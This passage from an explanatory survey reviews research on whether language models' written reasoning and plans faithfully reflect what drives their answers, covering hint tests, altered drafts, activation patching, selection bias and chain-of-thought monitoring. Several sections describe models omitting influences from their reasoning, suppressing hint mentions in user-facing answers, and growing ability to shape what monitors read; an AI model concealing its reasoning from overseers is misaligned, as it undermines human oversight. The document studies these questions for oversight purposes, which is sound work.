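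Hints that appealed to the model's own supposed earlier answer had the lowest rate, 35.5% of 650 cases. Some of those 650 switches may have been unrelated to the hint, since reordering the options alone moved answers to the target in 186 cases. If 186 of the switches were coincidences that the reasoning didn't explain, the rate among the rest would be about 50%.

Written reasoning can also omit influences other than artificially planted hints. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They removed these shared features to see how much the answer depended on them. Some features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

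### A draft followed by an answer

The closest parallel to a plan followed by a text is the output of a reasoning model that writes a long private draft and then a separate answer for the user. Because the answer often contains its own explanation, the model can follow the draft or reason again while writing the answer, just as a model with an outline can follow it or decide the content again as it writes.

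Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested which of these happens. They used six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 88 questions about global facts from the MMLU exam collection. They changed the conclusion of finished drafts to a wrong option in two ways. In the abrupt version, they added a sentence or two announcing the new answer without support. In the argued version, another model wrote a plausible argument for it.

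The models then answered twice, once immediately and once after writing an explanation. Xiong and colleagues define "draft reliance" as the share of cases in which the two answers were the same, and "draft-answer consistency" as the share of answers that match the altered conclusion. The table gives the results on the science questions, in percent, for drafts written by two other models.

| Model | Draft reliance | Abrupt, immediate answer | Abrupt, with explanation | Argued, immediate answer | Argued, with explanation |
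|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 48.7 | 76.8 | 23.1 | 39.1 | 19.7 |
| R1-8B | 68.2 | 71.9 | 41.5 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| R1-14B | 71.2 | 46.7 | 24.3 | 60.2 | 54.3 |
| R1-32B | 67.1 | 40.5 | 17.4 | 62.6 | 42.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| OR1-32B | 66.8 | 23.6 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

For most of the models, writing an explanation changed about 30% of the answers, usually away from the altered conclusion. For one question about Tunisia, the draft ended with option B. QwQ-32B chose B when it had to answer immediately but A after writing an explanation that cited a survey, so the explanation was evidently more than a summary of the draft.

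The name "draft reliance" is misleading, however, because a model that ignored the draft and worked only from the question could give the same answer both times and score 100%. QwQ-32B has the highest reliance in the table but the lowest average consistency (about 20%), so it often kept the same answer by rejecting the altered conclusion both times.

A model can score low on consistency and still depend on the draft. The altered draft argues at length for one option and then briefly concludes in favour of another, so the model may be following the argument instead of the conclusion. The larger models followed the new conclusion more often when an argument supported it, which fits this explanation. Changing only the last line of an outline creates the same conflict if the three remaining items all support the old verdict.

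On the easier MMLU questions, both scores were generally higher. R1-32B matched the altered conclusion in 82% of cases on average, compared with 41% on the science questions. For OR1-32B, which other developers made by giving R1-32B further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the figures were 50% on MMLU and 30% on the science questions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this training made models less responsive to their drafts. That is plausible, but OR1-32B also produced repetitive text on MMLU, so the larger drop there is less reliable.

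The researchers also inserted misleading steps in the middle of drafts and checked whether the model either rejected the step and kept its conclusion or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. On the science questions, R1-32B did one of these 46% of the time when the step relabelled the options without comment, and 63% of the time when it presented the new labels as a correction. That wording also described the correction as reliable, so its apparent authority may have mattered as much as its form. For outlines, an experimenter could compare unmarked edits with edits labelled as revisions.

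The two ways of answering also suggest a test for plans. An experimenter could ask the model for the essay's verdict right after the outline and compare it with the finished essay's verdict. If the two often differ, the model reaches the verdict while it writes.

### Editing a step and patching its hidden states

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching on the same items. The prompts contain invented facts about invented words, so the model can't know the answers from training. Suppose the facts are that the lom of Dax is Wug and the pim of Wug is Fep. Asked for the pim of the lom of Dax, the model writes "Wug" as its first step and answers "Fep". The prompt also says that the pim of Tove is Zib, so changing the first step to "Tove" should change the answer to "Zib".

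In the text-editing test, the researchers replace "Wug" with "Tove" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. In the patching test, they keep the word "Wug" but replace the hidden states at its position with those from another run in which the lom of Dax was Tove. Both tests succeed only if the model gives the predicted answer.

The questions needed two to six steps. For Qwen3-4B, text editing produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases, and patching at layer 8 did so in 76.9% of 851. On matched items, text editing's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher, with only the text edit working in 111 cases and only the patch working in 14.

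Several controls support the patching result. Copying the same states to a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so the location mattered. Patching after the model had given its answer never changed it. Patching in states for a word from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that word only 1% to 15% of the time. The researchers also patched the fact in the prompt and had the model write all its reasoning again, which worked in 83% of cases. They treat this as the most that patching could achieve and report that patching the steps reached about 96% of that ceiling, although 76.9% is closer to 93% of 83%.

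Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far the answer depends on the stated steps. A simpler explanation fits the numbers better: the patch is a weaker intervention. When the model continues after the altered step, everything before that step is the same in both tests. The model can therefore bypass the step equally easily in both, so bypassing alone can't explain why text editing works more often.

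The difference must come from how each intervention changes the step. Replacing a word changes the hidden states at its position in every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the keys and values of the lower layers unchanged, so they still represent "Wug". If the researchers had replaced the states in every layer with those from the edited text, the two tests would have been the same computation. The patched states also came from a run with a different prompt, and when the two words had different numbers of tokens, the patch covered only part of the step.

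The results by problem length support the same conclusion. The gap between text editing and patching was 20.2 points for two-step problems and 6.6 for six-step ones, which the researchers interpret as a warning that text editing misleads most on easy problems. But patching worked 75% to 79% of the time at every length, so text editing must have worked at least 95% of the time on two-step problems and at most 86% on six-step ones. The gap narrowed because text editing worked less often on long problems, perhaps because more could go wrong after the edit. If the model had bypassed its steps more on easy problems, patching should have worked less often there.

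Results from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B are better evidence that some steps have little effect on the answer. Patching produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases, compared with 67.6% for text editing. Patching's success rate fell from 68.4% for two steps to 29.7% for six. At most 19% of patches produced a third answer, so more than half of the failures left the original answer in place. The model had apparently reached that answer in some other way, or the patch was too weak to change it.

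The researchers are cautious about generalizing because they tested only small models from one family, on a lookup task far simpler than mathematics or code. They also acknowledge that an edited word is visible in the context while a patched state is not. They still recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds. This is reasonable because an edit, like a patch, shows that a model can follow a changed step but not that it was using the original one.

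Someone who wants to steer an essay through its outline will edit the outline's words, so editing the words is the right test for that purpose. Testing whether the outline's hidden states carry information that its words omit requires patching.

### Testing only the successes

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) also kept only correct answers, which they called standard practice. The aim is to avoid confusing unfaithful reasoning with failure at the task.

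Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what this does to the score. Let $C=1$ if the original answer was correct and $A=1$ if the model responded correctly to the edit. The score for correct cases minus the score for all cases is

$$\frac{E[AC]}{E[C]}-E[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

Counting only the problems a model originally solved inflates its score if the model responds better to edits on those problems. Pan and Pan gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3 and then changed an intermediate value in each. The model responded correctly in 50.7% of all problems and 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 points. This implies a rate of about 43% for the problems it had originally got wrong. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smallest could be due to chance.

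Difficulty explains some of this gap, because problems with fewer operations are easier both to solve and to solve again. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap. The edits changed the problem rather than the model's existing reasoning, so the size of the gap may not carry over to tests that edit a model's own steps.

A test of plans that keeps only good texts makes the same kind of selection. Suppose 60 of 100 essays are good, and the model follows an edited outline in 45 of the good essays and 16 of the 40 poor ones. The true rate is 61%, but a test that keeps only the good essays gives 75%. The formula gives the same 14-point difference, $(0.45-0.61\times0.60)/0.60=0.14$.

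With plans, the bias can also go in the opposite direction. If many outlines are poor, the good essays may be the ones where the model ignored its outline. A test limited to good essays would then understate how much the model depends on its plans.

Filtering by agreement is at least as risky. Wang and colleagues analysed only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, where reasoning made the least visible difference. Similarly, testing edits only on essays that matched their outlines excludes many cases in which the model ignored its plan. The ratio of Somov and colleagues' two scores also has this limitation, and is best read alongside the scores themselves.

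Pan and Pan recommend testing every case whenever the right response to an edit is known, but note that most tasks in ordinary language have no single right response. For essays, judges can at least record whether the edited item appeared in each text, regardless of the text's quality.

### Where the analogy fails

A supervisor can check an outline by comparing it with the essay. A chain of thought is harder to check because people usually want to know whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and they can't see that computation. A correct answer doesn't show that the chain of thought is faithful. Agreement between an outline and an essay is also useful in itself. A client who approved three topics and received an essay on them got what they agreed to, even if the model would have chosen the same topics without the outline.

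An outline may also omit details it isn't meant to specify, such as examples or jokes. Hint tests don't need a rule about which omissions are acceptable, because the experimenter knows that the hint changed the answer.

Most of these experiments also rely on questions with one right answer. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tried to avoid this requirement by reversing the first step of a model's reasoning and having another model rate how similar the old and new answers were. High similarity counted as evidence that the reasoning had no effect. On a question about global warming, the model gave nearly the same answer (0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1) when forced to start from a denial of human influence. The evidence is thin because the main figure comes from 30 traces, although the setup describes 500 questions.

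Similarity would be a poor measure for essays. If an edit changes one item in a 30-item outline, the new essay should closely resemble the old one, but the method would count that resemblance as a failure. Two essays written from the same unedited outline may also differ a great deal, and the method would count that difference as a success.

Experimenters can also want opposite responses to a changed chain of thought and a changed plan. A model that notices a false step in its reasoning and corrects it is reasoning well. But a plan item such as the cost of paving isn't false, so a writer that quietly restores air and noise has overridden its user. Lanham and colleagues also regard reasoning as suspect if the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, whereas an early decision is no problem for a plan that reports it.

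Late steps in a chain of thought also differ from late items in an outline. Ye and colleagues corrupted individual steps and found that those after about 70–85% of the way through a chain had little or even a negative effect on the answer. That is unsurprising if the answer is already clear by then. But the last item of an outline is meant to guide its own paragraph, so it should matter as much as the first.

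The most important difference is probably that a model needs its reasoning to solve hard problems but needs an outline for few writing tasks. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of eight question sets. They suspect that the larger model could more often answer without reasoning. Any capable model can write three paragraphs about a high street without an outline, so a plan for such a task is nearly always as unnecessary as reasoning on an easy question. A model may have more need of a plan when writing a whole book.

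### Reading plans as a means of oversight

The case for reading what a model writes before it acts comes mainly from work on chains of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models which think in human language give people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommend the method only alongside others. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced model review another model's actions and the text it uses to plan them.

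*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can't carry out an open-ended search in a single pass, because it applies a fixed number of layers to each token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can take as many steps as the problem needs, and an observer can inspect them. This argument supports reading the reasoning on hard problems, but it gives little reason to trust a short outline that the model didn't need.

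In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave another reason to trust chain-of-thought monitoring. A model that can't easily shape its reasoning on request presumably can't easily hide something from a monitor either. This argument doesn't extend to plans, because models routinely shape outlines on request, and a user who asks for three neutral items will get them.

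Training may also help. Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method made reasoning and output more consistent with each other, and it improved monitoring even for models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. A similar reward could discourage outlines that give no hint of the essay's verdict. But that reward alone would still favor an outline that accurately predicts the essay, even if editing the outline had no effect on the essay.

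The case against relying on written reasoning has become stronger. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined two indirect warning signs: how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. These results are compatible with the March finding, which concerned how much control models had at the time rather than how that control was changing.

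Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. From tests of new models before their release, they conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that the models mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of their private drafts but in only 28.6% of the answers they wrote for the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, although a short answer may leave no room for such details. An outline that a client has to approve resembles the answer much more than the private draft. A model could reason openly about the owner of the car park in its draft and then present an outline of three neutral items. A supervisor who saw only that outline would learn less than one who could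 also read the reasoning.
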